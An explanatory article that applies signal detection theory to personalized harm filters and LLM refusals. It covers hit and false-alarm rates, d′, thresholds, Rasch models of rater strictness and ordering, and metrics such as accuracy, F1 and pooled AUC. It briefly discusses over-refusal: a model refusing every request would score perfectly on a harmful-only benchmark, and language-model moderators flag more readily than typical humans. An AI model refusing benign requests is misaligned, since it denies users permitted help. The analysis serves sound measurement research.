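# Discrimination and decision threshold in personalized harm filters

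## How signal detection theory describes a harm filter

A harm filter flags, hides or refuses texts that it classifies as harmful. Platforms use classifiers to filter posts and comments, and a language model also acts as a harm filter when it refuses a request as harmful. Personalizing a filter means fitting it to one user's judgments of harm, whether with a slider in a settings menu or by training a model on texts the user has labeled.

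The case for personalizing a harm filter is that people disagree about what it should remove. Participants in *Agent-Based User-Adaptive Filtering for Categorized Harassing Communication* (2026) chose which harassing tweets they wanted a filter to remove. Some chose none, others chose every tweet they received, and all five people who judged a tweet made the same choice for only 18% of the tweets. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) tests one response to this disagreement by comparing a universal filter, which flags every comment whose hate speech score exceeds 0.5, with a filter that uses each user's own annotations to set thresholds on several dimensions of content.

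When a personalized filter starts agreeing with its user more often, it may have become better at distinguishing what this person finds harmful from what they find benign. Or it may just be flagging less (or more) of everything, which also raises agreement if most of its earlier mistakes came from flagging too much (or too little). A user annoyed at hidden jokes will be pleased in both cases, but a filter that only flags less will also let more abuse through. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026), which personalizes language models' sensitivity to toxicity, has the same ambiguity in its results, because a drop in average error could come from personalization or from a general shift toward lower toxicity. Signal detection theory measures these two changes separately.

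### From radar screens to harm scores

The theory dates from the 1950s. Acoustics Today (2021) traces it to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, and illustrates the problem with a radar operator who must decide whether a blip on a noisy screen is a plane. *The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954) gave a mathematical account of an observer who receives a varying voltage and must decide whether its source is noise alone or signal plus noise. *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) applied the approach to people trying to see light signals against a uniform background. This brought it into psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. David Green and John Swets then wrote a book on it, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966).

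Psychologists needed signal detection theory because correct detections alone say little about how well someone detects. *Signal Detection Theory*, an encyclopedia entry by Wixted (2026), gives the example of a person who studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again, and gets a perfect score by answering "yes, I saw this one" every time. The person may have an excellent memory or may be an amnesiac who says yes to everything, and only a test that includes new faces would distinguish the two. A benchmark of only harmful requests has the same defect, since a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score.

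Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, write that the theory can be applied in any area of psychology where people must discriminate two types of stimuli. A harm filter faces the same kind of task. Harmful texts are the signal, benign texts are the noise, and flagging is the "yes" response. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply the theory to language models by counting refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and refusal of a safe one as a false alarm. They count every other response as a "no", including a clarifying question or a partial, safe answer. In a personalized filter, the user's own labels determine which texts are harmful, so the same joke can be signal for one user and noise for another.

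Two rates describe the filter's behavior. The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful texts that it flags, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of benign texts that it flags. The other two rates add no information, because the share of harmful texts it misses is 1 − H and the share of benign texts it correctly passes is 1 − F.

Signal detection theory assumes that a filter's hit and false-alarm rates depend on a harm score, a number the filter gives each text before deciding, with higher numbers meaning more harmful. The filter flags a text when its score exceeds a threshold. Many classifiers output this score. A chatbot that refuses requests usually does not, but anyone can still count its hits and false alarms, and the theory treats its refusals as if a hidden score had crossed a threshold.

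Errors occur because the scores of harmful and benign texts overlap. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with a made-up test for glaucoma in which healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading between 10 and 40 could come from either, so no cutoff in that range avoids both kinds of mistake. In a harm filter, a news report that quotes a slur may score higher than a politely worded threat. A threshold low enough to catch the threat would then also flag the news report. Lowering the threshold therefore raises both H and F.

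### Discrimination and criterion

Discrimination is how well a filter separates harmful from benign texts wherever its threshold lies. (The word has nothing to do here with unfair treatment.) The usual measure is d′, pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The criterion, c, measures readiness to flag:

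c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Both formulas follow from assuming that the scores of harmful texts and the scores of benign texts each form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If zero is halfway between the two means, the harmful mean is d′/2 and the benign mean is −d′/2. With the threshold at t, the share of harmful texts above it is Φ(d′/2 − t) and the share of benign texts above it is Φ(−d′/2 − t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the inverse of z. Applying z to both shares and subtracting gives d′, the distance between the means. Adding them gives −2t, and c is minus half that sum, so c equals t, the threshold's position relative to the midpoint. When c is zero, the share of harmful texts the filter misses equals the share of benign texts it flags, and a lower c means that it flags more texts. Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* instead measures the criterion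 from the benign mean (the "noise" mean, in his terms), which makes its values larger by d′/2.

Wixted compares two people on a face memory test. The first recognizes 84% of old faces and wrongly "recognizes" 16% of new ones. The second recognizes 98% of old faces but also "recognizes" 50% of new ones. They distinguish old faces from new equally well, with a d′ of 2.0 for both. Averaged over old and new faces, the first is right 84% of the time and the second only 74%, because the second says "old" too readily, with a c of about −1.

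Conversely, two models can separate cases about equally well but err in opposite directions. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models call an external tool when they should. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies (the average of accuracy on examples that need the tool and accuracy on those that don't) of 0.65 and 0.64. The gemma model rarely called the tool, even where it should have, while the Phi model called it on most examples, including many where it should not have, so the remedy for one would make the other worse.

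### The ROC curve and the area under it

A filter with a given d′ can have many pairs of H and F, depending on its threshold. Plotting H against F for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve starts at the lower left, where the threshold is so high that the filter flags nothing, and ends at the upper right, where it flags everything. A filter whose scores carry no information follows the diagonal between those corners, and the curve of a better filter bows further toward the upper left. Changing the threshold moves the filter along its curve, but reaching a higher curve requires a change in how the filter scores texts relative to one another.

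In an example from Swets and his coauthors, a radiologist who calls for follow-up whenever the probability of breast cancer exceeds 0.05 might have a hit rate of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.20. With a cutoff of 0.02, the rates might be 0.95 and 0.50. Swets and his coauthors leave readers to judge by eye whether the two pairs lie on one curve. The formula gives a d′ of 1.68 for the first pair and 1.64 for the second, so they lie on nearly the same curve. Without getting any better at reading mammograms, the radiologist would find 15 more of every 100 cancers at the lower cutoff and call for follow-up on 30 more of every 100 healthy women.

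The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, summarizes the whole curve in one number, from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation. It also has a concrete meaning. As Landy proves, the area equals the share of correct answers in a forced choice, where the judge sees one item of each kind and picks out the signal. For a filter, AUC is thus the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Under the bell-curve assumptions the difference between two such scores has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, and the chance that it is positive is

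AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

This conversion, like d′ itself, assumes that harmful and benign scores have equal spread, which real filters can violate. AUC computed directly from the scores does not need this assumption, and Wixted recommends it as often the more robust measure in applied work. For personalization, the choice of whose labels to use matters a good deal, because AUC computed on one user's labels measures something different from AUC computed on all users' labels together.

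### One filter at two thresholds, and a better filter

Suppose Filter A flags 90% of the texts its user finds harmful and 20% of those the user finds benign. If the user complains about false alarms, a developer can raise the threshold until the filter flags only 5% of benign texts. This leaves d′ at 2.12, so the new hit rate H satisfies z(H) = 2.12 − 1.64 = 0.48, which makes H about 0.68. Alternatively, the developer can build Filter B, which scores texts more as this user would and flags only 5% of benign texts while still catching 90% of the harmful ones. The last column of the table gives the share of all decisions that are correct when 5% of the texts are harmful.

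| | H | F | d′ | c | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.12 | −0.22 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Filter A, threshold raised | 0.68 | 0.05 | 2.12 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Filter B | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.93 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Raising Filter A's threshold increases its accuracy from about 0.81 to 0.94, and the far better Filter B adds only one more point. Of every 1,000 texts, 50 are harmful and 950 are benign. Filter A misses 5 harmful texts and wrongly flags 190 benign ones. With the threshold raised, it misses about 16 and wrongly flags about 48, so total errors fall by about two-thirds even though misses triple. Accuracy mostly depends on how a filter handles benign texts, because they outnumber harmful ones 19 to 1. A filter that flags nothing would have an accuracy of 0.95 here, slightly higher than Filter B's.

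The illusion depends on the proportion of harmful texts. If half the texts were harmful, raising Filter A's threshold would lower its accuracy from 0.85 to 0.82. When the signal is common, lowering the threshold can raise accuracy instead. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) points this out for a model that inspects photographs of damaged buildings. If a benchmark contains many dangerous buildings, a model that is more inclined to call any building dangerous can gain accuracy while its discrimination stays the same or gets worse.

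Comparing filters at the same false alarm rate removes the ambiguity. At F = 0.05, Filter A catches 68% of harmful texts and Filter B catches 90%, a gap that the choice of threshold can't explain. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) makes this kind of comparison between real moderation models. Iris Content Guard and a DeepSeek model have almost the same F1 on harmful requests, 88.8% and 88.5% (F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are right). But when each model's threshold is set to flag at most 5% of safe items, Iris Content Guard catches 78.6% of the harmful requests and the DeepSeek model catches 46.6%. The paper's explanation is that reasoning models' scores bunch up near 0 and 1, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging safe items also misses many violations.

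### Where the threshold should sit

None of this makes a moved threshold a fake improvement. For any filter, some thresholds serve a user better than others, and the theory includes a rule for finding the best one. It needs two inputs besides the scores: the base rate p, meaning the share of texts that are harmful, and the costs of the two kinds of error. The expected cost per text is

(1 − p) × F × (cost of a false alarm) + p × (1 − H) × (cost of a miss)

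Lowering the threshold slightly adds a few false alarms and a few hits. The exchange is worth making as long as the harmful texts it catches save more than the benign texts it catches cost. At any given score, the rate of exchange is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that score is among harmful texts than among benign ones, and it equals the slope of the ROC curve at that point. The filter should therefore flag a text when

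likelihood ratio > [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

Swets and colleagues credit the rule to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, and state a fuller version that also counts the benefits of correct decisions. When the bell curves have equal spread, the best criterion c is the natural logarithm of the rule's right-hand side, divided by d′. A filter with high discrimination therefore has its best threshold near the midpoint across a wide range of costs, whereas costs and base rates move a weak filter's best threshold far to one side.

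If 5% of texts are harmful, (1 − p)/p is 19, and Filter A's original threshold is best for a user who minds a miss about 30 times as much as a false alarm. The raised threshold is best for a user who minds a miss about 5.5 times as much as a false alarm. The weighted total of errors per 1,000 texts, with each false alarm counted as 1, is as follows.

| | A miss costs 30 false alarms | A miss costs 5.5 false alarms |
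|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 340 | 218 |
| Filter A, threshold raised | 522 | 134 |
| Filter B | 198 | 75 |

These two users could agree on which of any two texts is worse and still be right to want different thresholds. Giving either user the other's threshold increases that user's loss by more than half. Filter B gives both users a lower loss, even before anyone tunes its threshold.

Accuracy, by contrast, weights a miss and a false alarm equally. A developer who tuned Filter A for accuracy alone on these texts would raise c to about 1.39, where the filter catches only 37% of harmful texts and flags fewer than 1% of benign ones. Accuracy would reach 0.96, but few people who turn on a harm filter want this setting.

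The best threshold depends on the base rate as much as on the costs. If the user who minds a miss 5.5 times as much as a false alarm becomes the target of a harassment campaign, the share of incoming texts that are harmful might rise from 5% to 20%. The best c for Filter A would then fall from 0.58 to about −0.15, raising the hit rate to 0.89 and the false alarm rate to 0.18, even though the user's judgment has not changed. Base rates and costs also affect which filter is best. *Safety-Flag* (2026) uses this cost formula to rank language models as content moderators, with a false alarm costing one unit, and finds that no model is best in every condition. Qwen2.5-32B has the lowest cost in most conditions, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest where harmful content is rare, and Gemma-2-9B has the lowest only where harmful content is both common and costly to miss.

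In practice, the costs are hard to know. A bank can look up how much it lost to a fraudulent payment, but *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) observes that there is no external record of the cost of misjudging a borderline comment. It proposes using approximate costs that vary from text to text. If annotators split 6 to 4 on whether a comment is toxic, either decision is defensible, but if they agree 10 to 0, a mistake is a clear failure. This is a fair objection to the rule above, which assigns every miss the same cost. A user may mind a missed death threat a hundred times more than a missed insult, and a single threshold on a single harm score can reflect that only if the score already ranks the threat higher.

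Letting users choose the setting does not fully solve the problem either. Landy reports that in laboratory tasks with unequal base rates or payoffs, people typically move their criterion in the right direction but not as far as the theory recommends. Someone adjusting a filter's slider may well stop short in the same way. If so, they would be better off moving it further in the same direction.

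## Two ways users disagree about harm: strictness and ordering

Two people who agree on which texts are worse can still want different thresholds, because one of them minds harmful texts getting through more than the other does. People can also disagree about which texts are worse. A personalized filter has to match its user's own labels, so what personalization can achieve depends on which of these disagreements its users have.

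Suppose that user u has some internal measure of how harmful a text x is, h_u(x), and a personal limit, t_u:

u labels x harmful if h_u(x) > t_u

Strictness is how much a user calls harmful, and a lower threshold t_u makes a user stricter. Ordering is how the user ranks texts by harm, and it depends only on the harm scores h_u. The sizes of the gaps between scores don't matter, because applying the same strictly increasing function to h_u and t_u changes no label.

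If all users order texts by harm in the same way, a filter that has learned this ordering needs only one threshold per user to reproduce each user's labels exactly. A stricter user flags everything a more lenient user flags. Adding a constant to all of one user's scores (a user offset) has the same effect as moving that user's threshold. If users order texts differently, no set of thresholds on a shared score can reproduce everyone's labels.

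Suppose Ana flags a profane joke but not a post mocking a religion, and Ben flags the mockery but not the joke. A threshold on a single score s can reproduce Ana's labels only if s(joke) is higher than s(mockery), and Ben's only if s(mockery) is higher than s(joke), so no single score can fit both users, even with separate thresholds. If the filter scores the joke higher, a threshold between the two scores reproduces Ana's labels, but Ben can only hide both texts, hide neither, or hide only the joke, which he didn't flag. On this pair the filter has an AUC of 1 for Ana and 0 for Ben.

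A filter with one score for profanity and another for religious mockery, each with its own threshold, could satisfy both Ana and Ben. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* uses thresholds on several dimensions of content in this way. Such a filter would still fail if Ana and Ben disagreed about which of two profane jokes was worse.

### The Rasch model

Real labels are noisier than Ana's and Ben's. Someone may flag a joke today and let it pass tomorrow, so one reversed pair proves little. The Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for scoring tests, replaces the sharp limit with a probability:

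P(u flags x) = σ(h(x) − t_u)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. A user has a 50% chance of flagging a text exactly at their threshold, 73% for a text one unit above it and 27% for a text one unit below. The h has no subscript because, in this model, all users share one ordering. Users differ only in t_u, so if the model were correct, a filter would need to personalize only the threshold.

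Suppose the joke has an h of 1 and the mockery an h of 0, and that Ana and Ben both have a threshold of 0.5. Each has a 0.39 probability of flagging only the joke and a 0.14 probability of flagging only the mockery. About 11% of the time, one will flag only the joke and the other only the mockery, although the model doesn't distinguish Ana from Ben.

With enough users, the two-text test still works. The chance that a user flags only the joke, divided by the chance that the same user flags only the mockery, is

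e^(h(joke) − t_u) / e^(h(mockery) − t_u) = e^(h(joke) − h(mockery))

Because the threshold cancels out, 73% of people who flag exactly one of the two texts should flag the joke, whether they are strict or lenient. If that share were 73% in one group and only 40% in another, the groups would order the texts differently, and personal thresholds could not explain the difference.

Extensions of the model let users differ by kind of content, by adding a term for each user and each kind k:

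P(u flags x) = σ(h(x) − t_u + b_uk)

A positive b_uk means that user u flags content of kind k more readily than the rest of that user's labels would suggest. In effect, the user has a separate threshold for each kind, t_u − b_uk. This already changes the ordering of texts, because someone who is stricter about religion than about profanity moves every religious text up relative to every profane one. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) takes a similar approach. It fits a separate Rasch model to the texts that mention each of eight social groups, so each rater gets eight scores, instead of one, for their tendency to see hate speech.

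### Strictness and ordering among raters of hate speech

The largest application of the model to harmful text is the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*. It has 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, and 11,143 raters in the United States. Each rater received 26 comments and answered ten questions about each, on matters from disrespect to genocide. The model gives the log-odds that a rater chooses answer k over the next milder answer:

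log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

Here θ_n is the hatefulness of comment n, δ_i is the difficulty of question i (few comments score high on the genocide question), α_j is the severity of rater j, and τ_k is the difficulty of reaching answer k. Severity is the same as the threshold t_u, so, confusingly, a rater with higher severity flags fewer comments.

The raters' severities had a separation reliability of 94%, so nearly all the spread in the estimates reflects real differences in strictness rather than estimation error. Ten answers on each of 26 comments are therefore enough to measure a rater's strictness. This doesn't test whether raters share an ordering, because the model assumes that they do. Kennedy and colleagues also used fit statistics to remove raters whose labels seemed to be of poor quality, which could have excluded careful raters with unusual orderings, since their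 answers could fit the model as badly as careless ones.

Average differences between groups of raters also don't show whether the groups differ in strictness or in ordering. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) describes a study in which African American and LGBTQ raters judged online comments more toxic than other raters did. They may have been stricter about all comments, or only about those that attacked people like them.

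Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus to separate these possibilities. For 4,276 Black and white raters who had judged comments targeting each group, they estimated each rater's severity separately for the two sets of comments. For the median Black rater, the odds of choosing a more hateful answer were 1.42 times as high when a comment targeted Black people as when an equally hateful comment targeted white people. For the median white rater, the ratio was 0.97. If the same ratios applied to flagging, and each rater flagged exactly one of two equally hateful comments, one targeting each group, the median Black rater would flag the comment targeting Black people 59% of the time and the median white rater would flag it 49% of the time.

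This is a difference in ordering, but it is modest, and race predicts it only loosely. Both groups contained people who leaned each way. Relative to comments targeting white people, liberal raters also reacted more strongly than conservatives to comments targeting Black people, and women reacted more strongly than men. When Sachdeva and colleagues tested raters individually, most showed no significant lean, but each had judged only 26 comments, too few to detect any but a strong lean. Across eight racial categories, white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters were each significantly more likely to see hate speech in comments about their own group, but Latinx raters were not, despite a large sample.

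A filter also has its own strictness and ordering. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate comments from the same corpus. The hatefulness scores from the models' ratings correlated at 0.92 with those from human ratings, but all nine models flagged more readily than the median human. A higher threshold would fix only part of this mismatch for a typical user, because the models' thresholds also varied with the target of a comment. All nine were quicker to flag comments targeting Muslims than their other ratings would predict, and they were generally slower to flag comments targeting gay people. The high correlation also does not show that the models' ordering suits each individual user, because scores that pool many raters hide the differences between them.

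Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) examined whether raters share a single scale in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*. They had ten people judge whether each of 3,000 Italian social media comments about immigration was racist. The most lenient rater flagged 379 comments and the strictest flagged 1,575. These two must disagree about at least 1,196 comments, or about 40%, even if they order the comments identically. A high rate of disagreement is therefore not, on its own, evidence that people order texts differently.

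The statistical model in this study could divide the raters into as many groups as the data supported, each with its own scale of how racist a comment is. It found two groups, of six and four raters, with a correlation of 0.60 between their scales. If scores on both scales follow bell curves, that correlation means the two groups would order about 30% of randomly chosen pairs of comments differently. The groups mostly agreed about crude insults and neutral news, but differed over politically charged comments. Strictness varied widely within each group. In the larger one, one rater had about a 50% chance of flagging an average comment, while another reached that chance only for comments 1.4 standard deviations more racist than average.

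Cucco and colleagues had only ten raters, and they compared versions of their model with and without a correlation between the scales, but not a version with only one scale. Still, the raters had similar social backgrounds, so their differences probably did not come from a trait that a demographic questionnaire would measure.

### Ratings of requests to an AI assistant

A chatbot's filter has to judge requests involving many kinds of harm besides hate speech, from weapons to fraud. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the United States each rate the same 150 requests, giving 15,000 ratings. To create the requests, the researchers had a language model write 11 variants, from benign to clearly harmful, of each of 5,692 existing prompts. An algorithm then chose 150 variants, most of them borderline. Raters imagined that an assistant had given a helpful and accurate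 answer, and rated from 0 to 100 how much harm the answer could do. As a guide, asking about the weather in Seattle was 0, and asking how to traffic children across borders was 100.

People largely agreed at the extremes. They gave three clearly harmful prompts, added as a check, an average rating of 92, and three clearly benign ones an average of 7. They disagreed most from the middle of the range upward. One request that divided raters asked which tools or objects the academic literature documents most often in self-harm incidents.

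Li and colleagues then tested how much of the variation in ratings they could predict from features of the requests (such as the kind of harm) and from traits of the raters. The rater traits included ten demographic traits, such as age and political affiliation, and three psychological factors that summarized 21 questionnaire measures.

| Predictors | Share of variance explained (R²) | What it reflects |
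|---|---|---|
| Features of the request | 0.273 | Ordering that raters share |
| Traits of the rater | 0.023 | Strictness |
| Traits and combinations of traits | 0.069 | Strictness |

The two lower rows concern only strictness because everyone rated the same requests. In these regressions a trait, or a combination of two traits, can only move all of a person's ratings up or down together. For example, people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones.

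Raters order requests differently when a trait changes how much weight they give to some feature of a request. Li and colleagues found 21 significant effects of this kind, all small. For instance, more liberal raters gave lower ratings overall but put more weight on harm to children. The largest effect had a coefficient of 0.036. When a rater's trait and a request's feature are both one standard deviation above average, the rating changes by 0.036 standard deviations, which is less than 2 points on the 100-point scale.

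Even some of these effects may have little to do with ordering. White raters raised their ratings more than other raters did for requests involving child harm, self-harm and criminal activities. But these features raised ratings in general, so white raters may have used more of the slider while ranking the requests in the same order as everyone else.

People may differ in how they order harms more than the regressions show, because the regressions measure only the differences that the recorded traits predict. Two people of the same age, education and politics can still disagree widely. Models given a rater's own earlier ratings predicted that person's new ratings better than models given only average ratings. This suggests that individuals differ in lasting ways, but the differences could be in strictness, ordering or both. The features of the requests left nearly three-quarters of the variance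 unexplained. This remainder includes personal strictness, personal ordering, aspects of the requests that the features missed, and noise. Because each person rated each request only once, the ratings alone are not enough to determine how much of it is personal ordering and how much is noise.

### Labelers' thresholds at Facebook

A platform with a written policy can compare its labelers with an outside standard. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto et al., 2021) describes how a Facebook team used signal detection theory to check whether labelers treat posts from different groups alike. In the paper's example, labelers decide whether posts break a rule against bullying and harassment, and an expert in the policy labels some of the same posts. If the expert's labels are treated as correct, each labeler's hit rate and false alarm rate can be calculated, and these are used to estimate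 the labeler's d′ and threshold.

The method then applies the rule for the best threshold in reverse. If a share p of posts break the policy, the labeler's threshold is the best one for somebody who thinks a miss is as bad as this many false alarms:

[(1 − p)/p] / (likelihood ratio at the threshold)

Suppose that 10% of the posts from each of two groups break the policy. A labeler has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.05 on group A's posts, and rates of 0.90 and 0.10 on group B's. The labeler discriminates about equally well for both groups, with a d′ of 2.49 for group A and 2.56 for group B. But the labeler in effect treats a miss as equal to 3.3 false alarms for group A and 9 for group B, flagging a post from group A once the chance of a violation reaches 23% and a post from group B once it reaches 10%. Anyone who considers errors equally bad for both groups would want to correct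 this difference in thresholds.

Bakalar and colleagues point out that the bell-curve assumption fails and the inferred threshold is wrong if posts fall into three types, such as obvious violations, obviously benign posts and ambiguous ones. They also caution that a low d′ is hard to interpret, because the posts may be difficult or the labeler may be rushing.

A developer could run the same calculation on the users of a personalized filter, with the majority's labels in place of the expert's. The threshold would show how strict a user is compared with other people, and d′ would show how closely the user's ordering matches theirs. At Facebook, a low d′ is a sign of trouble because labelers are supposed to apply the policy. In a personalized filter, a low d′ may mean that the user has a different ordering, which the filter should learn, or that the user was rushing.

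### When a user's label is wrong

Treating each user's labels as the truth is reasonable where people differ in values. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that disagreement between raters often reflects real differences in judgment, and that discarding it loses information. But some labels reflect inattention rather than judgment. In the PluriHarms study, the researchers excluded 8 of 108 participants for failing at least one attention check, even though participants were paid $15 an hour. Users who label texts to set up a filter face no such check unless a developer adds one.

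Carelessness is easy to mistake for a personal ordering. Someone who labels at random will agree with nobody about which texts are worse, so they will seem to need more personalization than anyone else. To account for this, Cucco and colleagues suggest adding two limits to the model. The lower limit allows for a rater who flags some texts at random, even harmless ones, and the upper limit allows for a rater who misses some blatant cases because they are tired. With limits of 0.05 and 0.90, for example, a rater would flag 5% of the most harmless texts and miss 10% of the worst.

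Having a user label the same texts twice can show whether they are careless or just unusual, which comparing their labels with other people's can't. A personal ordering reappears in the second set of labels, while random errors mostly don't. So Kennedy and colleagues want raters to be consistent with themselves, but not necessarily with one another. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) also argues for checking self-consistency in subjective tasks, and its authors knew of no earlier hate speech work that had done so.

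There is little evidence on how consistently people judge harm. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), five members of a research team labeled toxic texts and, on average, gave similar texts similar labels 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the labeling scheme. The paper draws no statistical conclusions from so few people, and ordinary users may well be less careful than researchers who study annotation. A user's consistency limits how well any filter can match that user's labels.

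Judgments also change over time. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) note in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* that most work with human labels assumes they are stable, although people's judgments rarely are. A change in strictness alone can look like a change in ordering. Suppose a user is irritable on Monday and flags a mild insult, then is in a better mood on Friday and lets a harsher one pass. A model trained on both labels would learn that the mild insult is worse, which the user did not think on either day. Having the user label a few of the same texts in each session would reveal the change in strictness.

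Asking a user to label the same item repeatedly won't reveal a mistake the user makes every time. Sachdeva and colleagues observe that when members of a group use a reclaimed slur among themselves in a friendly way, people outside the group may mistake it for hate speech. A user who misreads it will probably flag it every time. If the user would withdraw the flag on learning the context, a filter that reproduces the label perfectly still hides something the user would not call harmful.

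## Which metrics reveal discrimination and which do not

Developers usually judge a personalized filter by a single metric, computed on held-out labels. Most common metrics can improve just because the filter has become as strict as its user, even if it ranks texts no better than before. A short proof about rankings shows which metrics have this problem.

### What a user offset cannot change

Suppose a developer replaces every score s that a filter gives one user's texts with g(s), where g is strictly increasing. Then g(s₁) > g(s₂) whenever s₁ > s₂, so the texts keep the same ranking. A threshold flags every text ranked above some cutoff, so the possible sets of flagged texts also stay the same. Each set has one hit rate H and one false alarm rate F, and these pairs make up the ROC curve. The curve and the area under it therefore do not change.

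A user offset is the case g(s) = s + b, and it leaves the ranking unchanged. So does stretching the scores or putting them through the logistic function. The proof fails if the system clips scores. On a scale that ends at 1, adding 0.3 to scores of 0.75 and 0.9 turns both into 1, and the filter can no longer rank one text above the other. The proof also doesn't cover separate offsets for different kinds of content, which do change the ranking.

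The proof holds only if g is the same for all the texts compared. If each user has a different offset, the ranking within each user's texts stays the same, but one user's texts move up or down relative to another's. A metric that pools scores from several users can therefore change even when no user's own ranking does.

### Accuracy and F1

Take a filter that gives four texts scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and two users who label them as follows.

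| Score | Lenient user | Strict user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | benign | benign |
| 0.4 | benign | harmful |
| 0.6 | benign | harmful |
| 0.8 | harmful | harmful |

For both users, the filter scores every text they call harmful above every text they call benign. Each user's AUC is therefore 1.0, and so is per-user AUC, the average of the two. Learning more about how these users order texts could not raise the filter's per-user AUC.

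With one threshold for both users, the filter can still match at most 6 of the 8 labels, an accuracy of 75%. A threshold of 0.7 matches all four of the lenient user's labels but only two of the strict user's. A threshold of 0.3 does the reverse, and one of 0.5 matches three for each user. Flagging everything or nothing matches only four labels in total.

Adding 0.4 to the strict user's scores turns them into 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. A threshold of 0.7 now gets all 8 labels right, raising accuracy to 100%. Leaving the scores alone and giving the strict user a threshold of 0.3 would have produced the same decisions.

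F1 also rises, from at most 0.80 to 1.0. It equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of hits, false alarms and misses. Because F1 does not count the benign texts that a filter correctly passes, a large benign majority distorts it less than it distorts accuracy. In the earlier example, where 5% of texts were harmful, raising Filter A's threshold lifts its F1 from 0.32 to 0.52, while Filter B, which discriminates better, reaches 0.63. F1 therefore separates Filter B from the adjusted Filter A more clearly than accuracy did, but changing the threshold alone still produces most of Filter B's gain over the original Filter A.

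F1 also depends on how strict the user is. A filter that flags everything has an F1 of 0.86 for a user who calls 75% of texts harmful and 0.40 for a user who calls 25% harmful. An F1 score averaged over users therefore depends partly on which users were included.

Balanced accuracy corrects for the base rate but still depends on the threshold. It equals (1 + H − F)/2, and Stanislaw and Todorov list H − F, along with the proportion of correct responses, among the measures that confound discrimination with readiness to say yes. At Filter A's d′ of 2.12, a developer could raise balanced accuracy from 0.75 to 0.86 by moving a user's threshold from c = 1 or c = −1 to c = 0, without changing how the filter ranks texts.

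### Pooled AUC

AUC is threshold-free when it is computed on one user's texts, but not when it is pooled across users, which means comparing every text that anyone called harmful with every text that anyone called benign.

In the two-user example, the harmful labels have scores of 0.8 from the lenient user and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 from the strict user. The benign labels have scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from the lenient user and 0.2 from the strict user. Pooled AUC is the fraction of the 16 harmful-benign pairs in which the harmful label has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. The two harmful labels at 0.8 are higher in all their pairs, which adds 8. The one at 0.6 is higher in three and tied in one, which adds 3.5. The one at 0.4 is higher in two, tied in one and lower in one, which adds 2.5. The total is 14 of 16, so pooled AUC is 0.875.

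After the offset, every harmful label has a score of at least 0.8 and every benign one has a score of at most 0.6. Pooled AUC rises to 1.0, and per-user AUC stays at 1.0. If the developer had instead lowered the strict user's threshold to 0.3, pooled AUC would have stayed at 0.875. Both versions of the filter flag exactly the same texts for both people, but the version with the offset would look much better in a table of pooled AUC.

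Six of the 16 pairs compare two labels from the same user, and the filter orders all six correctly. It loses points only on pairs that set a text the strict user called harmful against one the lenient user called benign. With more users, pairs like these soon dominate. If N users each contribute the same number of harmful labels and the same number of benign ones, then

pooled AUC = (1/N) × per-user AUC + (1 − 1/N) × cross-user AUC

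With 100 users, 99% of the pairs in pooled AUC compare one user's harmful text with another user's benign text. A filter that learned to order texts better would probably order many of these pairs better, so pooled AUC responds to discrimination. But a rise in pooled AUC doesn't show whether the filter learned about texts or about users.

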